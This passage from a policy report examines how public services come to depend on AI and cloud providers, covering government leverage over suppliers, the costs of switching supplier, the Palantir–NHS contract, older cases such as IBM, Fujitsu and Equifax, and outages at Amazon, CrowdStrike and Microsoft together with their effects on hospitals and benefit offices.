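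The US Defense Production Act of 1950 is one of the broadest of these powers. It lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure, and to fill them before its other orders. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, while one that complies is protected from claims by customers whose orders are delayed. In January 2001 the Clinton and then the Bush administration used the Act to make gas companies keep supplying PG&E, Diablo Canyon's owner, when the companies feared it couldn't pay. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests.

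The Act has limits. Congress has to renew most of it periodically, and the Act's regulations let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. It is unclear whether an AI provider's terms of use count as terms of sale, or whether the government could demand a version of a model that the provider doesn't normally offer. But the US government has other tools. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Roytburg reports that the company took both offline.

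These powers work best for the government of the country where the provider has its headquarters, staff and machines. An Estonian minister can't use the US Defense Production Act to keep a school app running. If US agencies used it to claim scarce computing capacity, their orders would go ahead of Estonia's. A foreign government that taxes or fines a US company also risks a dispute with Washington. In June 2025 Canada dropped a digital services tax that would have fallen mainly on large American companies, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

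Brazil did better in 2024, when its Supreme Court blocked the social network X for more than a month, until the company complied with court orders and paid its fines. The court could wait because no Brazilian hospital or benefits office needed X to do its work. A state that depends on a provider still has all its legal powers, but using some of them could disrupt its own services. Cities have even less power. Most cannot tax a provider's profits or change the law on its contracts, and only cities where the provider wants to build can refuse it a permit.

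### The record with older suppliers

Governments rely on private companies partly because the companies are better at the work. Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation* describes a UK agreement with Google Cloud that is meant to replace decades-old systems in police forces and health trusts. The agreement includes training for public servants and bars Google from training its models on government data. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which Forrester regards as a way to avoid lock-in from the start. A benefits office that refused all such deals would avoid depending on an AI provider, but its claimants might wait longer for decisions.

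Governments have sometimes confronted suppliers they relied on. The US government sued Microsoft for monopolisation in 1998 while its own offices ran on Windows. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary threatened to let other companies make Cipro, Bayer's patented antibiotic. Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents.

That threat worked because a patent tells competitors how to make the drug, and other manufacturers were ready to do so. An AI provider keeps its model's trained parameters secret, and permission to copy the model would be useless without them. Weapons makers sell mainly to governments and usually need a licence to sell abroad, so they can't easily stop supplying their own defence ministry. AI providers, by contrast, earn most of their money from businesses. States have managed powerful suppliers before, but often with advantages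 they don't have over AI providers.

Some critics of AI providers think better contracts would solve much of the problem. Chuck Flint, who heads an advocacy group, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026) that agencies accepted the providers' standard terms when they should have negotiated terms for control, access and disputes before signing. On this view, the leverage is real but exists because agencies bought carelessly. Flint recommends one provider, Cohere, which is a reason for some caution, but the general point still applies to any agency that hasn't yet signed.

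### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

Sacks's remark about failing companies was a reply to OpenAI. The day before, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said the company wanted banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" to help finance its data centres. Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, so lenders accept a lower interest rate. On $100 billion of debt, a rate one percentage point lower would save the company $1 billion a year, and taxpayers would bear the loss if it failed.

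Friar soon withdrew the suggestion. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her softer version, in which the private sector and government would each be "playing their part". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. However, Tom's Hardware (2025) noted that OpenAI had proposed wider federal support, including manufacturing incentives for data centres. Officials said they were not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

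Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) she asked the White House whether it planned to prop up AI companies with public money. In a second letter, from January, she accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to pass the cost of failure to the public (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

OpenAI may get the financial backing it needed from a supplier instead of the government. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia was in talks to guarantee $250 billion of debt for an OpenAI data-centre campus in Ohio (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Critics called the arrangement circular because Nvidia would also help finance the chips. A private guarantee keeps the risk off the government's books, but OpenAI's failure could then damage Nvidia.

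The government's position has become less clear since 2025. In June 2026, President Trump spoke of making the public partners in AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By October he was saying that the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Taking a stake in a company would not itself be a rescue, but the government would then lose money if the company failed, which would give it another reason to prevent that.

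Commentators disagree about whether a government bailout is likely. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that no technology company is "too big to fail", because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that Washington is drifting towards the policy it followed with the banks in 2008. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (Sherer) urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse a bailout.

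Governments rescued banks in 2008 partly because people and businesses needed them to make payments the next morning. Albergotti's argument is convincing for a company whose customers could manage without it for a few weeks while finding another. Sacks's five companies could probably replace a failed competitor within months, but a benefits office that had laid off its caseworkers would need a replacement before the next payment date. If enough public services depend on a provider in this way, a government may have to choose between supporting the provider and letting the payments stop.

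## How hard it is for a public service to change supplier

If its AI provider failed or became too expensive, the hypothetical benefits agency would have to spend $90 million to move to a rival, almost none of it on exit fees.

### Where the $90 million goes

Moving the data is cheaper than people often assume. Cloud companies charge "egress fees" for sending data out of their systems, but at Amazon's list prices for its US data centres, sending out 500 terabytes costs about $30,000. Google, Amazon and Microsoft announced in early 2024 that they would waive these fees for customers who leave altogether. Converting the records is harder. Any system can open a scanned letter, but the links between a claimant, a medical report and an old decision may exist only in the supplier's own format. Suppose the agency spends $8 million converting such records and checking that none went missing.

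The agency also has to rebuild its search. Many AI systems find documents by meaning, using a list of numbers that a model computes for each passage. Another model's numbers aren't comparable, so the agency has to compute them again. For 100 million pages of 500 tokens each, at ten cents per million tokens, this would cost only $5,000. People then have to check whether a search for "back pain" still turns up the right letters.

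Security approval adds $7 million. The new system has to recognise each caseworker and show only the files that person may see, and security staff have to approve it before it handles real claims. US agencies normally buy cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, the federal security review, which has often taken suppliers a year or more. An agency that has to move this spring therefore can't switch to a rival that hasn't passed, however good its model is.

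The agency spends another $15 million on prompts, the written instructions that staff have tuned to one model. Suppose it keeps 5,000 old letters with correct summaries for testing. The present model summarizes 4,850 of them correctly and the new one 4,860, but the new one fails on 100 letters that the old one got right. Caseworkers have learned to look out for the old model's mistakes but don't yet know the new one's. Engineers rewrite the prompts, run the test again, and may find that improving the summaries of one kind of letter has made those of another kind worse. If the agency also paid to fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on the agency's own examples, it can keep the examples but usually can't take the trained model to a new supplier.

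Connections to other software cost the most, at $25 million. An AI system that books medical assessments or drafts payment changes needs access to the calendar, the payment system and the appeals database, with the right permissions, and it has to fail safely. Anthropic published a shared standard for such connections, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. The protocol makes connections easier to reuse, but it doesn't replace the ready-made tools that a supplier includes in its own product.

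Retraining staff costs $15 million. The last $20 million pays for about eleven months of the rival's service while the old one is still running, because switching everyone over in one night would put people's rent at risk.

AI coding tools are making some of this work cheaper because they can now convert formats and rewrite connections quickly. If they cut the cost of data and connections from $33 million to $10 million, the total switching cost would fall to $67 million, and the yearly price under an equal split would fall from $26 million to $23.7 million. Approvals, retraining and the months of running both systems at once would cost as much as before.

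An agency that has lost its own engineers pays more for nearly every part of changing supplier, because it has to hire consultants or the outgoing supplier to explain what it owns.

### Cheap first years

An agency takes on these costs gradually, often starting with an almost free offer. The General Services Administration's $1 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic are part of OneGov, a programme it launched in April 2025 to negotiate one price for the whole US government. Other companies soon joined the programme.

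| Product | Announced in 2025 | Price | Introductory term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | 6 August | $1 per agency | One year |
| Anthropic's Claude | 12 August | $1 per agency | One year |
| Google's Gemini for Government | 21 August | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026 |
| Microsoft's Copilot | 2 September | Free for agencies on its top licence | Up to 12 months |
| xAI's Grok | 25 September | $0.42 per agency | 18 months |

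Unlike the other offers, Microsoft's came with discounts on its other products that can last until September 2029. An agency that takes the free Copilot is also renewing its commitment to Microsoft's email, document and cloud services.

These deals offer little evidence so far about renewal prices. Anthropic's deal ended early, when the General Services Administration dropped the company during its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's first year ended only in August 2026, and xAI's term lasts until March 2027.

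In 2021, after a series of cyberattacks, Microsoft gave US agencies free security upgrades for up to a year and sent engineers to install them. ProPublica reported in 2024 that former Microsoft employees described this as a plan to displace competitors, since agencies would find it costly and awkward to remove the upgrades when the trial ended. Many agencies later paid to keep them. Microsoft said it had only been responding to an urgent government request for better security, and both accounts could be true.

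Palantir's first contract with the English health service, for a Covid-19 data store in March 2020, was priced at £1. A two-year contract for about £23 million followed that December. When NHS England, which runs the service nationally, was late in buying a permanent platform, it paid to extend Palantir's existing work, according to HSJ's *NHSE pays £11.5m to extend Palantir data contract*. Palantir then won the contract for the permanent platform.

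### Why so few cloud customers leave

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, while Google had 5% to 10%. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The authority blamed technical differences between clouds and the fees for moving data. It also found that Microsoft charged more for its software when customers ran it on a rival's cloud. It calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

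A lack of competing bids for a large customer's contract is better evidence of lock-in than a low switching rate, because satisfied customers also stay with their suppliers. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports that Amazon was the only bidder for a ten-year, £472 million contract with HM Revenue & Customs, the UK tax authority, in March 2026. Rivals may have judged that they couldn't win because of the cost of moving the tax authority's systems.

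The authority's inquiry group had recommended that it consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that lets it set rules for a company's conduct. In March 2026 the authority announced a softer approach to the cloud, under which the two companies promised to change their transfer fees and how well their services work with others. It also said that in May it would open a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software, including Copilot. That investigation may matter more to a benefits office than the fees, which were a tiny part of the $90 million.

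### The NHS and Palantir

The NHS Federated Data Platform is the best-documented current test of whether a public service can leave a supplier. It connects records that hospitals keep in separate systems, so staff can see waiting lists, free beds and operating theatre times together. In November 2023 NHS England awarded the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group of companies led by Palantir. Palantir's role is much like an integrator's, although the platform isn't a language model.

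The contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform began in March 2024 and commits the NHS to only three years. After that, ministers could extend it by two years, then by one year twice. Politicians and journalists call March 2027 the "break clause", but Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that the term just means the option not to extend. The NHS had to give notice by December 2026 if it wanted to stop.

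On 3 June 2026 the cross-party Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state*, a report on digital government that urged ministers to use that option. The committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) calls Palantir's role an "unacceptable point of weakness". The committee wanted an in-house replacement or a British supplier, and a fully costed exit plan by the end of the year. Its objections were partly political. According to the House of Lords Library, it pointed to Palantir's work for the US military and immigration services, and said the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with depending on a few suppliers.

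NHS England replies that it planned for an exit from the start. Its *Contract explainer* says the NHS can export its data at any time and owns the "canonical data model", a set of shared definitions for things such as dates, beds and appointments. The NHS also owns the tools it commissioned, and other companies can offer applications on the platform. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the underlying software. The company has argued that its software improves results and that it works under its customers' control, according to The Next Web's *UK committee urges break clause on Palantir's £330M NHS data contract*.

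Two weeks later, MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee asked how an exit would work (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Matt Hennessy, who runs data and analytics for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault. He said a hospital can take its boxes to another bank, but leaves behind some of the tools it used to build their contents. He agreed that organisations that previously had very little technology were most at risk of lock-in. These organisations also seem to have gained the most from the platform.

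Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, advised the MPs to get a guarantee that the data model contained none of Palantir's intellectual property. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had read the contract, said it also gave Palantir ownership of "know-how", which he had never seen in a contract. If the NHS owns its definitions but not the knowledge of how to run them, changing supplier would be harder than the list of ownership rights suggests.

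NHS England counts its in-house engineers among its protections against lock-in. But Hennessy said the service had lost data specialists to voluntary redundancy, and Ayub Bhayat, the official in charge of the platform, accepted that NHS England and the local boards that plan care would have fewer digital staff.

Preet Kaur Gill, then the responsible minister, told the committee, "We are not locked into Palantir." That was legally correct, but there was little time to switch. Bhayat said the original purchase had taken more than 15 months, and in June 2026 only nine months of the committed term remained. Rob Thompson, the health department's chief digital officer, said such changes took between one and three years, and that improvements to the existing platform would have to stop while a new one caught up. The existing platform was already live in 139 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals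 and other local services.

By November, a government review had concluded that the NHS could not practically replace Palantir within four months, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026). Hegarty, who works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against Palantir, called that finding nonsense because the contract obliges the company to keep supporting the service for up to 24 months after it ends. Foxglove's argument is stronger, because the NHS needed a replacement by March 2029 rather than March 2027, although the later deadline would still have been tight.

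On 16 November 2026, James Frith, a health minister, told MPs that the government would extend Palantir's NHS contract for two years and then end it. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search for a new supplier will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. The search will favour open standards and leave more room for British technology, but Frith didn't say whether Palantir may bid.

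The extension may be too short. It ends in March 2029, and an eighteen-month tender that starts in the second half of 2027 would end between January and June 2029. The NHS would be choosing a supplier at about the time the old contract runs out, before any hospital has moved. It would then have to rely on the 24 months of exit support or extend again, and either could keep Palantir in place until March 2031, when the original seven years end. Starting the tender earlier would help more than adding any new clause to the contract.

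It is also hard to tell what the NHS would lose by leaving. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told the committee that nobody knows what would have happened without the platform. Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, but its final report is due in 2029, according to Stan. Ministers weighing an exit could picture the disruption, but nobody had properly measured the platform's benefits.

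Palantir gained two years because its customer ran out of time. It doesn't seem to have threatened anyone or raised its price. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) quotes an email in which the company's chief lobbyist told MPs that Palantir would use the two years "to better position itself for future contracts".

### IBM, Fujitsu and Equifax

Older contracts show more clearly what suppliers do once a public service depends on them. In December 2006 Indiana hired IBM to run applications for food aid, health cover and cash benefits, under a ten-year contract that grew to about $1.3 billion. Call centres and online forms replaced local caseworkers, and about 1,500 state employees moved to a subcontractor, ACS. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks found that the state denied more than a million applications in three years,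 54% more than in the previous three.

Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled Indiana's contract with IBM in October 2009. The state could leave because it took over IBM's subcontracts and kept ACS, whose staff knew the work. It also brought back more face-to-face help. The two sides then spent about a decade in court, where IBM pursued its contractual rights hard but had little leverage because the state had already left. Judges awarded IBM $49.5 million, largely for handing over the subcontracts and equipment, and awarded the state $128 million in damages. In 2019 Indiana's highest court upheld the result, which left IBM owing about $78 million and gave nothing to the families who had lost benefits in the meantime.

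The UK's state-owned Post Office had a much harder time leaving Fujitsu, whose Horizon accounting system it introduced in 1999. Horizon showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and more than 900 people who ran local branches were convicted in cases that relied on its data. The contract also made it harder to find the truth, because the Post Office had to pay extra if it requested more than a set amount of detailed transaction data in a year.

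A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that Fujitsu's Horizon system had serious faults, yet the Post Office kept paying for it. The Post Office spent about £31 million trying to move Horizon to Amazon's cloud, then gave up. In 2023 it extended its arrangements with Fujitsu twice, for £16.5 million and then £36 million. It was also building its own replacement, which it had hoped to finish by March 2025. But the estimated cost rose from £180 million to more than £1 billion, and the Post Office needed Fujitsu for even longer.

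Fujitsu mostly benefited from this position, but by 2024 it may have wanted to give it up. It stopped bidding for new government work that January, and its European head told the Post Office that the company was worried about continued reliance on a system as old as Horizon. The Post Office had to keep paying Fujitsu anyway, because no branch could open without the system.

Equifax, the US credit-reporting company, has used its position as a supplier of income data. Benefit agencies have to check what applicants earn, and many use The Work Number, an Equifax database that employers and payroll companies fill with pay records. Equifax acquired the database in 2007 by buying TALX for about $1.4 billion. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, accused TALX of reducing competition by buying rivals, and TALX settled.

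Mark Begor, Equifax's chief executive, has told investors that the company usually raises Work Number prices each January. The division that runs the database had revenue of about $2.4 billion in 2024 and kept roughly half of it as profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items. Businesses with close competitors rarely keep that much, but the margin isn't a direct measure of what benefit agencies overpay, because much of the money came from lenders and employers.

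An agency can ask applicants for payslips instead, but this takes longer and some applicants drop out. It can also use state wage records, but these are often months old. From January 2027, a 2025 law will require many adults on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, to prove that they work or qualify for an exemption. States will need many more checks, and Equifax will be selling to them as they face a legal deadline. Equifax's advantage comes from data that nobody else has. An AI provider whose model has several close rivals would find it harder to raise prices every year, unless it also held records that its customers couldn't get elsewhere.

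### Public bodies that moved

The northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in 2024 to replace Microsoft's office software on about 30,000 government computers. By October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, with over 100 million emails and calendar entries, to open-source programs. That December its digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, said that nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice, a free alternative to Word and Excel. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million that year completing the move.

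On those figures, the 2026 spending would pay for itself in about seven months, although they exclude earlier costs and the time that staff lost. Parts of the move went badly. Judges and court staff complained of delayed and missing emails, and Schrödter acknowledged mistakes. The remaining workplaces still needed Microsoft because their specialist programs depended on Word or Excel. Connected tools like these were also the invented agency's most expensive problem.

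Schleswig-Holstein had a public IT company, Dataport, to do much of the work, and politicians who kept supporting the switch when users complained. Such political support can end years after a switch begins, as it did in Munich. The city spent about a decade moving some 15,000 computers to Linux, a free operating system, and then voted in 2017 to go back to Windows.

The UK government has also left Palantir once. In 2022 the company built a system for Homes for Ukraine, which matched refugees with British hosts. It charged nothing for the first six months and then received contracts worth £4.5 million and £5.5 million. The housing department has since replaced the system. *Palantir's UK troubles expose the limits of free tech deals* (Dark, 2026) lists this among several recent losses for the company, and Gill offered it to the health committee as evidence that the NHS could leave too. It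 is weak evidence for that because only one department ran the refugee scheme and applications had fallen well below their peak, whereas hospitals use the NHS platform to decide which patients get an operating theatre the next day.

France's domestic intelligence service is a closer match for the NHS, because it uses Palantir to connect large amounts of essential data. It first signed with the company in 2016, after the Paris attacks, when it needed a working system quickly. French companies, including ChapsVision, have since developed alternatives with government encouragement. But in December 2025 the service renewed Palantir's contract for three years, so any French successor will probably have to run alongside the American system before replacing it.

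## What happens when a provider fails

A public service that needs a year or more to change supplier can't switch during a breakdown. It has to either wait for the supplier to fix the fault or find another way to do the work. Breakdowns are therefore useful evidence of dependence, showing what stops working when a supplier becomes unavailable without warning.

### The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025

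On Monday 20 October 2025, people trying to log in to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, started getting error messages at about 9.30 a.m. (Scott, 2025, *What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?*). The fault was in Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a timing error in the software that keeps a list of network addresses up to date.

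The trouble began at 7.48 a.m. British time with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Amazon changes these addresses constantly as it adds machines and removes broken ones. A program called the Planner writes new lists of addresses, and another called the Enactor puts them into DNS. Amazon runs three copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

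Amazon ran three Enactors so that it would have spares, and this redundancy helped to cause the failure. That morning one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but while it worked, a second Enactor installed a much newer list. The slow one then overwrote the new list with its old one. The second Enactor, during its routine clean-up of outdated lists, deleted the old list that had just gone into use. This left DynamoDB's entry in the address book empty, and none of the three Enactors could repair it.

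Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 10.25 a.m., but the whole outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Amazon rents out virtual servers that run on physical machines. The system that manages those machines has to renew a short lease with each one, and it needs the DynamoDB database to do so. Many leases had expired by the time the database came back. So many machines then needed new leases at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers held back incoming work, restarted parts of the system, and had renewed all the leases by 1.28 p.m.

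New servers could now start, but a backlog of network settings left many of them without a working connection. Automatic health checks on the equipment that distributes traffic gave contradictory results and removed working capacity until engineers turned off automatic removal at 5.36 p.m. Most services were back to normal by 10.20 p.m., but some customers' data-analysis systems did not recover until the next day.

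Servers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in another region could still use those copies. But in every region, some users of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, had trouble logging in because one step of the login went through Virginia. Amazon's call-centre product also failed, and callers heard busy tones or silence. An agency that planned to take calls when its website went down could have lost its phone line to the same fault.

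The outage affected HMRC, the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions and the agency that licenses drivers, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025). The minister gave no figures for how many people they had turned away, and the government didn't yet know the cost. A health minister was not aware of any effect on the NHS (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2025). In a House of Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (2025), Viscount Stansgate asked whether the British services affected had known that they relied on data in America. Lord Leong replied for the government that most businesses knew Amazon was a large provider, but this doesn't show that they knew where the data was.

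The outage showed that four large departments had no immediate substitute for at least some of what they got from Amazon. It lasted less than a day, so it can't show whether a department would pass the one-week test of dependence.

### Hospitals in 2024

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects business computers. Windows machines that installed it crashed, and staff had to go to each one and repair it by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) measured the effect on US hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already checking every few hours whether hospitals' systems responded over the internet, as part of a project to detect ransomware attacks.

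Tully and colleagues found disruption on 19 July at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they could observe. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as fetal monitoring and systems for viewing scans. Most of the disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days. The method detects computers that have stopped responding, so it can't show whether a doctor found another way to see a scan or whether any patient came to harm. The rise in failures was far too large to be chance. The researchers usually counted about six failures a day in the connections hospitals use to share patient records, but they counted 128 on 19 July.

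A longer failure began on 21 February 2024, when a ransomware gang disabled much of the system of Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth. Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse, which checks hospitals' bills and passes them on to insurers, and it handled 15 billion transactions a year. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (2024) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, taken about two and a half weeks after the attack. 94% reported financial damage and 74% a direct effect on patients, often because insurers were slow to approve treatment. Two-thirds said it was difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse. Most had found workarounds, but 81% called them only somewhat successful.

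Many of these hospitals failed the one-week test, even though Change Healthcare never treated a patient. A benefits office that thinks of its AI supplier as a back-office tool could fail it too. The percentages are probably somewhat high, because the association lobbies for hospitals and those in trouble had more reason to reply. The harm also varied, depending partly on how much cash a hospital had in reserve and whether it already had another vendor, according to a later summary by the American Hospital Association.

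### When several suppliers fail at once

A second vendor is no help if the same fault stops both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike's update caused one when it crashed computers at otherwise unrelated organisations.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all out of service at the same time. They belong to three competing companies, but an office with contracts for two of them might still have been left with neither. The timing alone doesn't show that one fault stopped all three. They may have relied on the same network company or cloud, or one may have failed first and its users overloaded the others by switching to them. It could also have been a coincidence, since AI services go down fairly often.

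On 18 November 2025, many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude because of a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A change to one of Cloudflare's databases had doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, which crashed the software that read it. An office that reached the same models through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud may have noticed nothing, so a backup's usefulness depends on the whole route to the model as well as on which company provides it.

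In November 2026 a run of failures made many people suspect a common cause.

| November 2026 | What failed | Stated cause | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | Microsoft's email and other office services | Old software defect, exposed by heavy load | Microsoft denies one |
| 13 | US air traffic communications and radar data | Router fault | Unproved |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase payments | Software bug | Unproved |
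| 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | Internal update | Unproved |
| 17 | Classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the agency | Indirect, according to the intelligence director |

Microsoft's failure began on the afternoon of 12 November and lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The defect behind it came from an update that Microsoft had installed in July on the servers that connect people to their email. Microsoft had tested the update mainly on weaker machines, where the problem was less severe (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Microsoft's final report (2026) lists three ordinary conditions that coincided on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved onto the email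 servers, and North American use was at its peak.

When one of Microsoft's servers froze, its traffic moved to the next, which then froze as well. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Microsoft couldn't fix the problem by undoing its latest change, Constantin reports, because the faulty code was months old. Copilot failed along with the email and documents that it searches.

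The aviation failure did more visible damage. A router in Arkansas disrupted radar and communications, leading to more than 12,000 cancelled flights (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the failure led to the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. They add that the Trump administration saw no sign that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

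The most plausible link to AI is indirect. AI models have found thousands of security flaws in widely used software, so organisations have been installing fixes faster and testing them less, and some of the fixes have broken things. The story came from three anonymous sources quoted in the Washington Sun, although *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) presents it as settled. *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (Crosscheck, 2026) rated two of the story's claims unproven and a third misleading.

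A government official and a bank executive have supported parts of the story on the record. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems didn't restart properly after staff fixed a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, blamed recent banking glitches on rapid security updates prompted by AI. Both men were in a position to know about their own organisations' problems, but neither statement explains the router in Arkansas or Microsoft's defect from July. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites the journalist John Herrman's view that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence".

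If Clayton and Moynihan are right, AI can make failures cluster even where no AI service has broken down. Thousands of organisations use PHP, and they all install a fix in the same few weeks when someone finds a serious flaw in it. A hospital, its bank and its cloud company could then have trouble at the same time, with no contract between them that would explain it.

### Going back to people

After the Amazon outage, Baroness McIntosh asked in the Lords whether people still had the basic skills to go back to pen and paper. Lord Leong replied that the National Cyber Security Centre had published guidance.

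Departments have plans for outages. PublicTechnology reports that HMRC expects most of its core systems to keep working in an internet outage, because private lines connect its offices to them. Those lines would be little use if the company that hosts the systems failed, and up to 60% of the government's computing runs in the cloud. HMRC also mentioned other ways to get in touch and manual processes "where appropriate", and the Department for Work and Pensions promised support through "alternative methods", but neither gave the result of a drill.

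When ordinary software fails, staff usually lose records and tools but still know how to make decisions. AI can also replace part of their judgment, so when it fails, people have to take over that part of the job, and the office may no longer have enough staff who can do it.

Suppose a benefits office receives 800 claims a day and has 100 caseworkers who can each handle eight. AI summaries raise that to twelve, so the office cuts its staff to 67. If the summaries then fail for five working days, the remaining caseworkers can handle only 536 claims a day, and 1,320 claims pile up. Once the AI works again, the office can handle 804 claims a day, only four more than it receives, so clearing the backlog would take 330 working days. If everyone worked 10% longer, it would take about sixteen. An office with so little spare capacity can turn a one-week outage into a delay of more than a year for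 some claimants, and counting only the hours offline would leave out almost all of that delay.

That calculation assumes that the remaining caseworkers are as good without AI as they used to be. The best-known evidence against this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. From then on, the centres turned the AI on or off depending on the date of the examination.

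The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, no higher than before the centres bought it.

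The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in comments quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

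The doctors seem more likely to have become less attentive than to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months, since they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who get used to relying on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

A Norwegian trial found that doctors who used AI and then lost it were not significantly worse at detecting polyps than before they had it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the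 seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results before and after AI differed significantly.

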